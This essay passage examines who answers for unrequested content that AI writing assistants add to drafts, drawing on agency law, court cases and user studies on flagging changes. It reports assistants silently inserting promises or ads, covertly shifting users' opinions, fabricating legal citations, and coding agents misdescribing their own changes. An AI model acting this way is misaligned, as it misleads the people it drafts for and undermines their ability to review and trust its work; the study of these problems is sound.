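One person's words can count as another person's statement. When Donald Trump accused Barack Obama in March 2017 of having tapped his phones, Obama denied it through a spokesman, Kevin Lewis. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses this example in *Proxy Assertion* to explain how a proxy can commit a principal. The principal must authorise the proxy to speak for them, and the audience must understand how speaking through a representative works and know that the proxy has this authority. The proxy's words then commit the principal as if the principal had spoken, even if the principal is asleep at the time. If the principal knows the statement is false, the principal is the one lying.

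A spokesperson who takes questions can't keep to a script. Ludwig compares such a spokesperson to a ghostwriter, since the principal explains the views and the spokesperson chooses the words. The principal is accountable for the gist, but can disavow anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's instructions or details too specific for the principal to have intended. In April 2017, Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, claimed that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". According to Ludwig, people did not take the administration to be committed to his claim.

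By these standards, the discount is not the principal's statement. The principal asked the assistant to announce a delay, and a price cut is not a detail of that announcement. If the assistant had written to Dana openly as the principal's representative, the principal could disavow the offer, as the administration could disavow Spicer's remark.

An email in the principal's own name also fails the condition about the audience, because Dana doesn't know a proxy is involved. This makes a disavowal much harder for her to accept. Reporters at a press conference know that a spokesperson may stray from the official position, and they can ask for confirmation. Dana has no reason to ask, and "my assistant added that" will sound to her like an excuse.

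If the principal read the offer before clicking "send", they made it themselves, even though the assistant wrote the words. If they missed it, they never intended to make an offer but gave Dana every reason to think they had made one. That matters partly because, on Ludwig's account of ordinary assertion, someone who asserts something gives the audience permission to rely on it, and Dana can only go by what she receives.

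An AI assistant may not qualify as a proxy, since Ludwig defines the role for agents who perform it intentionally. But a message sent by software that isn't an agent can still commit a person to something. An automatic out-of-office reply, for example, can commit someone to being back on Monday, because that person set it up and readers recognise what it is.

Ludwig adds that in many contexts the principal's silence afterwards counts as endorsement, even of a statement that exceeded the proxy's instructions, provided that the principal clearly knows about the statement and has had a chance to disavow it. An unread sentence in the principal's sent folder doesn't meet this condition. But if Dana replies, "Thanks for the discount!" and the principal reads this and does nothing for three weeks, Dana may fairly conclude that the offer stands.

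### Signing text that feels like someone else's

A signature would be reasonable evidence that the signer had adopted AI-written text if people regarded such text as their own. In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues tested whether they do. Thirty people each produced four postcards to a friend from an imaginary visit to New York and published them on a website. They wrote one postcard unaided. The other three used text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Participants could change up to 30 words in one, choose among three versions of another, and only accept the third as given.

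Draxler and colleagues found that participants tended to say AI-written postcards should belong to the AI rather than to them. But when the 30 participants filled in a blank author field, only six or seven mentioned the AI for each of the three methods, and most gave their own names. The researchers call this mismatch the "AI ghostwriter effect".

The effect was much smaller in their second study, in December 2022. The 96 participants received finished postcards and chose the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3" as well as their own names. Of these, 71 credited the AI for a postcard they believed it had written, and 79 credited a human for one they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written. In the first study, only seven people had credited the AI for a postcard they couldn't change. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different, but offering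 the AI as an option probably made a large difference.

An email is more like the first study than the second, because it has a sender's name and no list of possible authors. Even with the list, how much people felt that a text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they credited the AI.

Many participants who saw no need to credit the AI described it as a tool. One compared a human ghostwriter to a personal assistant, who wouldn't necessarily sign their own name. Another thought not crediting the AI was fine if the user had checked the text before sending it. Ghostwriting ordinarily follows a similar norm, which a signer breaks by sending a draft unread.

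Nobody's job or friendship depended on these postcards. Draxler and colleagues think the low stakes, if anything, made people more willing to credit the AI. That seems plausible for a personal message, where the recipient might take offence at the AI's involvement. But an employee facing a complaint about an email would have an obvious reason to mention the assistant.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

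A principal who discovers an added opinion may say, "Yes, that's what I think." Experiments on biased writing assistants suggest that this is weaker evidence than it seems that they would have agreed beforehand.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts, sentence by sentence.

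People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, writers who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the unaided group by 0.38 on average, but those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20. People with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

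The writers' opinions also differed after the task. In a survey, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, or about a fifth of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), which most researchers would call small. Few people noticed the assistant's slant, and even among those whose own view it contradicted, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

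Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not track how each person's opinion changed. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues did ask beforehand in two later experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the opinions of those who wrote unaided. The difference also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

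In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. Scientific American reports that on these topics, too, the shift included people who used none of the suggested text. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference.

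### What later agreement proves

The survey by Jakesch and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far to discount a person's later agreement with what an assistant wrote. Suppose 100 people use the assistant that favours social media, and 45 of them then say that social media is good for society. Without the assistant, about 35 would have said so. If the assistant pushed nobody the other way, about ten of the 45 agreed because of the assistant and the other 35 would have agreed anyway. Endorsement is therefore some evidence of what a person thought before, but a developer can't use it as proof that the assistant only wrote down what its user already believed.

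The same concern might seem to apply to ordinary persuasion. People often change their minds because of what they read or hear from a colleague, and their new opinions are still their own. If an assistant suggests a good argument and the writer finds it convincing, there may be nothing to regret.

This fairly describes some cases, but good arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people who read a plain list of the assistant's arguments before writing changed their opinions less than people who got them as suggestions while writing. Most people in the experiments also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's points easier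 to recall.

So a principal can sincerely hold an opinion that the assistant gave them, and be ready to defend it, without having consented to putting it in their text. Something the principal wrote before seeing the draft, such as an email from the previous month, is better evidence of what they would have approved. Similarly, an assistant that learns a user's preferences from the drafts they accept may be learning partly from preferences that its own drafts shaped.

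The researchers deliberately gave the assistants in these experiments a strong bias, and they measured only short-term effects. The suggestions also appeared while people were writing, and reading a finished draft may influence them less. It is even less clear whether the findings apply to promises and facts. A principal is unlikely to come to believe that they meant to offer Dana a discount, but they might well come to believe the story about late survey data after repeating it a few times.

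### What the recipient may rely on

In 2020 Stanford HAI noted that it was unclear who is responsible for the errors of AI communication assistants. The law is fairly clear about what Dana may hold the principal to, which is one part of that question.

An agent can sometimes bind a principal without permission. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If a shop owner privately forbids the manager to give discounts but lets the manager deal with every customer, a customer who is given 10 per cent off can usually hold the shop to it. The owner then has to take the matter up with the manager.

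Dana doesn't need this doctrine when the principal clicks "send", because the email is then the principal's own. The doctrine fits better when an AI agent sends the email itself. The principal gave the agent access to an account that Dana has dealt with for years, so her belief that the offer is genuine traces to the principal. Courts that treat software as an instrument rather than an agent could reach much the same result by treating the message as the principal's.

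Dana's belief still has to be reasonable. She can accept an offer of 10 per cent off without checking, but she ought to check an offer of 90 per cent off. Common-law courts may also refuse to enforce a discount if she gave nothing in return for it, unless she relied on it. Even if the principal wins on that point, he or she might lose Dana as a client.

In the best-known case about a company's chatbot, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers while booking a flight to Toronto for his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

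Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Low (2024), in a mailing list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, picked out this reply as one of the two key passages. A principal who tells Dana that the assistant is to blame is making an argument similar to Air Canada's, and it will probably fail too.

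The Civil Resolution Tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. If an assistant invents a reason for a delay and a careful principal has good grounds to believe it, the principal may not have been negligent. Someone who makes a binding promise has no such defence, because a court will enforce a contract however careful they were.

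### Lawyers who file what an AI wrote

Courts have been stricter with lawyers than most people would be with the sender of an email. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed a filing that cited court decisions that didn't exist. His colleague Steven Schwartz had gotten them from ChatGPT without LoDuca's knowledge. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. LoDuca had written none of the false material, but under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it.

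*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, is closer to the problem of unrequested additions. The lawyer said he had written his briefs himself, then used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and had not expected it to add false material. Of the 23 quotations from earlier decisions in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Although he had asked only for better prose, the court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

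Judges seem to face milder consequences than lawyers do. The appeals court that took the Mississippi diversity case away from Judge Wingate in October 2026 did not fine or otherwise sanction him.

These cases show that "I didn't ask for that" is a weak excuse once a signer has committed to checking a text. They don't show that everyone who signs AI-drafted text should face a penalty for not checking it. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, clients pay them to do it, and courts base decisions on what they file. The person emailing Dana has made no comparable promise to her.

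### A release altered before signing

A signer has more legal protection when the other party made the change without disclosing it. In the Sixth Circuit case *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), the retailer Dayton-Hudson offered John Hand, a lawyer who had lost his job there, $38,000 to give up all claims against the company. Hand retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, but added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. A company official signed the new version, and Hand later sued on both claims.

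Hand admitted that he had wanted to "turn the tables" on his former employer. The court found that he had committed fraud by not telling the company about the changes. It excused the official for not reading the release, because the rule that binds people to what they sign doesn't apply when a trick, rather than carelessness alone, kept them from reading it. It then approved correcting the release to match the original offer, so Hand lost his claims.

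A discount added by the principal's own assistant differs in two ways. Dana hasn't tricked anybody, so the principal can't use the decision to get out of the offer at her expense. And the assistant probably didn't plan to deceive anyone, whereas Hand chose his typewriter with care. But the court's reason for excusing the official still partly applies between the principal and the company behind the assistant. The official didn't look for changes because the release looked exactly like the document he was expecting. An email that opens with the news the principal asked for, in the tone they asked for, gives them a similar reason to stop looking.

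One of the three judges, Harry Wellford, added that Dayton-Hudson had a reasonable right to rely on Hand because it had been Hand's client. People check a draft less when they trust the drafter, and that trust is often reasonable. A company that encourages people to trust its assistant shouldn't be able to put all the blame on them for not checking.

The court also discussed *Holbeck v. Williamson* (1931), in which a seller said nothing despite knowing that a buyer had misunderstood who would pay certain taxes. The seller couldn't profit from this silence. By the same reasoning, if Dana realises that the discount is the assistant's mistake, perhaps because the principal told her last week that the price was final, she shouldn't pretend she thought it was genuine.

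### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had only limited control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

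Someone emailing Dana has far more control than those pilots did, because they can take as long as they like and delete any sentence. Calling them a crumple zone is an exaggeration if the discount is in the second line of a three-line email. The comparison becomes more apt as the drafts get longer and more numerous and the additions get harder to spot. Experiments on automation have found that people miss many of a system's errors even when the correct information is in front of them. A company that knows this but still relies on the user's click as its main safeguard has arranged for the user to take the blame when the safeguard fails.

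Users may also get less credit for a good draft than blame for a bad one, as Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argue about AI-written text in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023). People usually earn credit for a text through skill and effort, and writing with an AI model takes less of both. But they can deserve blame for a harmful text just for being careless, and using a model doesn't make carelessness more excusable. Dana will think less of a thoughtful apology if she learns that an assistant wrote it, but she will still expect the discount even if she learns that an assistant added it.

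This asymmetry isn't necessarily unfair. A restaurant that buys in its desserts gets little credit when they are good but is rightly blamed if the cream has gone off, because it chose the supplier and could have checked the desserts before serving them. However, the restaurant can bill the supplier for its losses, while a user of an AI assistant usually can't bill the provider.

Some of the postcard writers in the study by Draxler and colleagues worried that recipients would take offence at a message the sender hadn't bothered to write. People who don't mention the assistant for this reason keep the credit for the message, so they have little reason to complain when recipients also hold them responsible for it.

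### Whether the signer should bear the whole loss

There is a strong case for making the signer fully liable, even for an addition the assistant did not flag. The signer chose to use an assistant, saved time by using it and was the last person who could have stopped the email. None of this is true of Dana. If senders could escape their promises by blaming software, recipients could not rely on emailed offers, and senders who regretted one would have a convenient excuse.

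This argument is convincing about what the principal owes Dana, but it doesn't settle who should ultimately pay. The principal could honour the $500 discount on Dana's $5,000 invoice and then recover some or all of it from the developer, as the restaurant compensates a diner and then bills its supplier. Dana needn't know about that recovery or wait for its outcome.

Making people pay for a mistake is useful partly because it encourages them to prevent the next one. This works poorly on users when an assistant's additions are silent. In the earlier example, an assistant drafts ten million emails a day and adds an unwanted promise to one in 50,000. Suppose each promise costs its sender $500. Someone who sends 20 emails a day will lose an average of $73 a year, while spending a minute reading each draft, at $1 a minute, would cost them $7,300 a year. A sensible user would accept the loss even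 if they were fully liable.

Across all users, these promises cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. If the developer had to pay a tenth of this, it could justify spending up to $3.65 million a year to prevent them. The developer can also see patterns across millions of drafts, whereas a user sees one odd sentence and may put it down to bad luck. Even without liability, competition gives the developer some reason to act, but not much if users don't notice the additions.

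The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the error being rare and hard to spot. If the assistant added a discount to every tenth email, reading the drafts would be well worth the user's time. A user who knew about the discounts and still sent drafts unread would deserve to bear most of the loss.

Making developers pay also has drawbacks. Developers might respond with assistants that ask about trivial details or refuse to write anything containing a number. Some users would falsely claim that the assistant had added a promise they regretted, although a record of the request and the draft would usually show whether it had. The developer could also fairly object to paying for an offer that the user had noticed and left in, or for one that came from an instruction such as "do whatever it takes to keep this client".

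### The developer's share and the employer's

The developer's share of responsibility should therefore depend on what its assistant did to the draft and what the user could know about the change. It should be largest when the assistant, without telling the user, adds something unrequested that benefits the developer or its partners. GitHub Copilot did this when it inserted product tips into pull requests. The programmers had not asked Copilot to recommend Raycast, and they should not be held responsible for the recommendation merely because it appeared under their names. The developer's share should be smaller when the assistant has made a reasonable guess about an unclear request, and smaller still when it has told the user about the guess.

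Developers' terms tend to leave responsibility with the user. Draxler and colleagues report that OpenAI gave users full rights over what GPT-3 wrote and required them to publish it under their own name or their company's. This is a fair exchange when the user has read the text and wants it. It is less fair when the assistant adds something the user never wanted, such as an offer of a discount, because the rights to that sentence are of no use to the user.

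Compensation also can't repair every kind of harm. If an assistant tells Dana that the principal has been ill, there may be no financial loss to share, and no payment will make her forget it. Liability could still give the developer a reason to prevent such disclosures, but a court would struggle to set damages for them.

When the signer is an employee, the recipient will usually hold the employer responsible. A customer who receives a discount from a company's sales department doesn't care whether the salesperson or the assistant thought of it, and in most cases the company will have to resolve any problem it causes. In *Moffatt*, nobody suggested that a member of Air Canada's staff should pay. In *Mata*, the law firm shared the fine because the federal rules normally make a firm jointly responsible for what its lawyers file.

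The employer then has to decide whether to discipline the employee. An employee who had time to read one important contract, and had instructions to read it, has little excuse for missing an added clause. An employee has a better excuse if the employer chose the assistant, required everyone to use it and raised the daily target because drafting had become faster. Reading 40 drafts for a minute each takes 40 minutes. An employer that allows ten minutes leaves 15 seconds for each draft, and has therefore itself decided that nobody will read most of them properly.

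## Flagging additions or leaving them silent

An employee with 15 seconds to review each draft will probably miss an added discount, but may notice a line beside the draft that reads "I added a 10 per cent discount". This line is a *flag*, any mark or message that shows the principal what the assistant added and where. Unrequested substance without a flag is a *silent addition*.

### Five kinds of flag

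| Flag | What the principal sees | What happens if they ignore it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note outside the draft | A message about an addition or a problem | Anything already in the draft goes out | A few seconds of reading |
| Tracked change | The added words in colour, inside the text | The words may still go out | Clutter, and a habit of clicking "Accept all" |
| Bracketed blank | "[reason for the delay?]" | Dana sees the brackets | The principal has to fill or delete it |
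| Question before drafting | A question and no draft | No email goes out | Delay |
| Optional paragraph, left out by default | A suggested sentence with an "Add" button | Dana never sees the sentence | The principal may miss a good suggestion |

If an assistant adds a discount to a draft and flags it in a note, a principal who skips the note still sends the offer. Tracked changes can fail in the same way, because in most word processors a tracked insertion is already part of the document. Some editors hold each change back until the writer accepts it, which is safer, though one click on "Accept all" still lets everything in. An optional sentence offered separately stays out of the draft unless the principal adds it.

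Tracked changes also need an earlier text to compare with, such as an essay submitted for grammar correction. With only a nine-word request for an email, the assistant would have to write the plainest email that fulfills the request and then mark everything beyond it.

Leaving a blank in the draft is useful for facts that only the principal knows. A principal who overlooks the blank sends a message that is embarrassing but not false. A question asked before drafting is the hardest flag to ignore. It is worth the delay when the answer would change the whole text, for example when a letter to a landlord could either request a repair or complain about the last one.

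Leaving additions out of a draft isn't always better, because a principal who ignores an optional sentence may lose something useful. Suppose an assistant has 100 similar sentences to contribute, and principals would welcome 60 of them. The principals look at half of each kind, keeping the sentences they want and removing the rest. If the assistant puts the sentences in the drafts, all 60 welcome ones go out, along with 20 unwanted ones. If it offers them separately, 30 welcome ones go out and no unwanted ones. Putting them in the drafts therefore adds 30 welcome sentences and 20 unwanted ones, which is worthwhile only if an unwanted sentence does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a welcome one does good.

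The threshold of 1.5 is 60 divided by 40. In general, it is *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of principals who would welcome the sentence, and it doesn't depend on how many sentences they look at. For a polite closing line that 95 per cent of people want, the threshold is 19, so the assistant can add the line without flagging it. For a discount that 2 per cent want, the threshold is about one forty-ninth, and an unwanted discount costs far more than that.

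### Editors, interpreters and lawyers

Copyeditors also change texts that other people will sign. Under the *Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers follow, they show the author their edits and raise doubts about content as queries, which are short questions attached to a passage. They can make some mechanical changes without marking them, such as replacing two spaces with one. If a memoir dates a wedding to 1978 on one page and 1987 on another, the editor asks which is right. If the author ignores the query, the mistake stays in the book, but the author is responsible for it.

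Court interpreters follow a stricter rule. In US federal courts, professional standards forbid them to alter, omit or add anything, or to explain what a speaker said. If a witness gives an impossible date, the interpreter repeats it. An interpreter who can't tell what the witness meant may ask, but must make clear that the question is the interpreter's own. An AI assistant usually can't follow this rule, because a short request requires it to compose whole sentences. The rule does suit an assistant asked only to translate a dictated message.

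Lawyers negotiating a contract customarily mark their changes in each draft they return, so that the other side doesn't have to compare the versions word by word. In Formal Opinion 2013-189, the State Bar of California's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who deceitfully conceals a material change acts unethically by not alerting the other lawyer. John Hand did what this custom is meant to prevent when he retyped his former employer's release with an extra exception. Negotiators expect marked changes even though they have good reason to be suspicious of each other's drafts, and a principal, who has less reason to suspect an assistant, needs the marks more.

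### Highlighted changes

The closest experiment to flagging additions is in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), which tested an editor called InkSync. Thirty-five people customised sales emails for an imaginary travel agency, with OpenAI's GPT-4 suggesting edits. The researchers had arranged for about half the suggestions to contain subtle factual errors. In one task, whenever a suggestion introduced new information, the editor displayed a warning and offered web searches for checking it.

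With the warnings, participants kept out 43.5 per cent of the inaccurate edits, compared with 23.4 per cent without them. Adding a separate audit, in which a participant checked the AI's highlighted contributions to a finished email, raised the share prevented or detected to 73 per cent.

Participants first did the task without warnings, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also had to check facts about Madagascar or Malaysia by searching the web, which took 44 seconds per check on average. A principal can tell at once whether they meant to offer Dana a discount, so a warning might work better on promises than on facts. But errors were so common in the experiment that people had good reason to be wary, and a flag on a rare bad addition may get less attention.

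In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a tool of the same name for writing long documents, whose AI assistant could not change anything without confirmation. A dialogue box showed the old text on the left and the new text, with the changes highlighted, on the right. Twelve students used the tool to edit a 4,000-word article and write a short essay, and did similar tasks in Google Docs with Google's Gemini. The researchers chose at random which tool each student used first. The students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One said the highlighting made versions easier to compare and saved time.

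Even so, many participants said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely. Zhang, Du and colleagues give no count and did not measure how many bad suggestions got through. The students were doing set exercises, and they might have read more carefully if the article had been their own. But the result is believable, because a confirmation box requires only a click. Highlighting helps people who want to compare two versions but does little to motivate those who don't.

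In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI-written answers to patients, partly by giving the system instructions. When one doctor told it to remove the third sentence, it deleted the second. Highlighted changes helped doctors catch such mistakes quickly. The doctors had just typed the instruction and knew exactly what should have changed, so they had a clearer reason to look than a principal who may have no particular change in mind when reading a new draft.

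### What to highlight

If an assistant highlights the words its model rated least probable, it may miss the ones the principal cares about. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. One marked the code that the model had rated least probable, and the other marked the code that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the second kind. By the same logic, an email assistant should mark what its user is likely to object to. In an apology to a client, a model may rate "We will take 10 per cent off the invoice" as highly probable even if the user never agreed to a discount.

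Highlighting can also reassure people when it shouldn't. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Those who saw highlights linking each step of an answer to facts in the question spent nearly 25 per cent less time checking, but the highlights tended to make them believe the answer was right. A note that "this sentence is based on your emails" could have a similar effect if the assistant has misread the emails.

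*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It cites earlier research that found explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A note about the survey data should therefore link to the two messages behind the guess, so the principal can read them in a few seconds. A sentence about how thoroughly the assistant searched the inbox would give the principal nothing to check.

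### Forced pauses and questions

Some designers try to make people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by delaying the "Accept" button. Psychologists call such techniques *cognitive forcing functions*.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI and repeatedly rated how much they trusted it. When their trust rose above 8 out of 10, one version of the system made them wait ten seconds between seeing the advice and deciding. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. An email program can't keep asking for a trust score, but it could look for signs of haste, such as an approval four seconds after a long draft appears. Delaying every email would mostly inconvenience people who had already read theirs.

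Forced reflection did not work as well in a study of AI-assisted writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to imagine a key step failing or changing, a third did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". None of the three exercises significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the control.

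People who looked for assumptions over-relied less than those who imagined a failure. Their feedback was also the most accurate on average, but after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were lower than the control group's, so it is unclear whether the exercise helped or hurt. The questions also concerned the plan in general, whereas a question like "Do you want to offer Dana 10 per cent off?" concerns the specific sentence that may be wrong.

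Earlier studies disagree too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### AI-drafted police reports

Police forces already use several kinds of flag together. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's camera. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the draft contains bracketed placeholders where officers are supposed to add what they saw. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) calls these "insert statements" and treats them as one of two purported safeguards against errors.

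The public radio station KVPR (2025) reports that, according to Axon, officers must fill in the prompts and sign off on the report's accuracy before submitting it. EFF notes that an officer can also quickly delete the placeholders. Deleting "[describe the suspect's behaviour]" without adding anything removes the flag but leaves the description out of the report. Placeholders also mark only what the software detects as missing. If Draft One transcribes "I didn't take it" as "I did take it", the sentence will look complete and have no brackets around it.

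An officer who signs such a report may later rely on it in court, so other people also need to know where the words came from. EFF found that Draft One did not save its draft or any edited versions. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. Policing Insight reported that some police chiefs did not know which of their reports the software had drafted.

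California addressed this with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Only Utah had required disclosure before. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a police report drafted with AI must name the program and state that the report "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true, and the department must keep the first AI draft as long as it keeps the official report. CalMatters adds that an AI draft, other than the official report itself, does not count as the officer's statement, and that departments must keep an audit trail showing who used the software.

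A defence lawyer can learn from the disclosure sentence that some of the words may be the software's, but not which ones. The stored draft is more useful, because anyone can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. If the two are identical, the lawyer can ask whether the officer found nothing to correct or did not look. EFF points out that the duty to keep the draft creates major problems for departments using Draft One, which by design kept no record of who had written what.

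None of this necessarily helps the officer notice an error before signing, though an officer who knows that a lawyer may compare the versions has a reason to read more carefully. Similarly, a stored draft of the email to Dana would help only after she had received the offer.

### Too many flags

If an assistant reports everything it adds, the person it drafts for may face ten flags on one email, only one of which matters. At five seconds per flag, reading ten flags on each of 40 daily drafts takes 33 minutes, and most people will stop reading them long before that. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as permission prompts accumulated, which suggests how quickly this can happen.

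Suppose an assistant flags ten additions, one of them important, and a busy principal reads three of the flags at random. The principal has a 30 per cent chance of reading the important one. If the assistant instead keeps only the three flags it considers most important, the principal can read them all. Even if the assistant wrongly drops the important flag one time in ten, the principal sees it 90 per cent of the time.

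If an assistant filters out a flag, the addition becomes silent, and even a careful principal may miss it. Someone about to sign a lease might reasonably want to spend a minute reading all ten flags. An assistant could put the three most important flags beside the draft and the rest behind a link. It could also reduce the number of flags by making fewer additions.

Researchers tested how much marking is useful by having 140 research professionals at Accenture each write two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output (Fortune, 2024). The researchers highlighted likely errors, omissions and correct passages in varying combinations. MIT Sloan reports that a version with two of the three kinds of highlighting led people to scrutinise the text more carefully. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes that some added friction can improve accuracy without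 taking significantly more time. The participants had two substantial pieces of work to do, and someone approving a fortieth email might tolerate less friction.

Excessive flagging also shifts blame unfairly onto the principal. If an assistant discloses an added discount in the seventh of ten notes, and the other nine are trivial, the principal is less likely to give informed approval. The developer who buried the note this way might still say that the principal must have agreed to the discount because the assistant disclosed it.

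### Whether the assistant reports everything it changed

An assistant can decide whether to flag a change only if it recognises that it made one. If it drops "perhaps" from a student's sentence because it considers the word padding, it will think there is nothing to report.

Coding agents provide some evidence because they describe their own changes when they open pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 1.7 per cent had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. In a wider set of 432 partly or wholly misleading descriptions, the most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made (45.4 per cent). Another 22 per cent left out significant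 changes, which is the more worrying fault in a drafting assistant.

The 1.7 per cent figure is rough. The scoring method relied on signs such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed, and it missed almost half of the misaligned descriptions in a hand-checked sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found, more reassuringly, that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their code changes, though a description that covers nine changes and omits the tenth may still be very close in meaning.

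InkSync avoids part of this problem by making its model submit each change as a separate edit, with the old words, the new words and a label for new information. The model cannot change the document directly and summarise the changes afterwards, so every change is listed. The labels can still be wrong, but they agreed with a human check in 97.5 per cent of 200 cases. An email written from scratch has no old words to list, so the assistant would need to compare each sentence with the request.

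A second model could make that comparison. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, reports on models that compared a note with the transcript. They were good at spotting added or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, but close to guessing on missing content, at 0.50 to 0.63. This suggests that a second model would be better at catching an added discount than at noticing that a draft has lost the principal's "perhaps".

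Small changes are also harder to catch when the text around them has changed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each passage had kept its original meaning. When only the planted words had changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, DeepSeek wrongly approved 60 of 77, including one where it mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

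A short checklist of things like certainty, frequency and scope helped a great deal. With it, DeepSeek wrongly approved only one of 78 reworded passages and the other two models approved none, though Gemma 4 still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not test how many harmless paraphrases the checklist would reject, and the reworded passages often contained other possible changes of meaning. A similar checklist for email could cover promises, reasons, private facts and opinions that appear in the draft but not in the request.

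The danger is greatest when an assistant rewrites a whole document. In a pilot for *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), AI models rewrote 28 scientific papers, and none of the rewrites passed the checks for unchanged meaning. Some changed hedges, and others confused what the scientists intended to do with what they had done. The researchers then had the models edit one paragraph at a time. A user who only wants better wording would be wise to ask for the same.

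### Keeping notes out of the email

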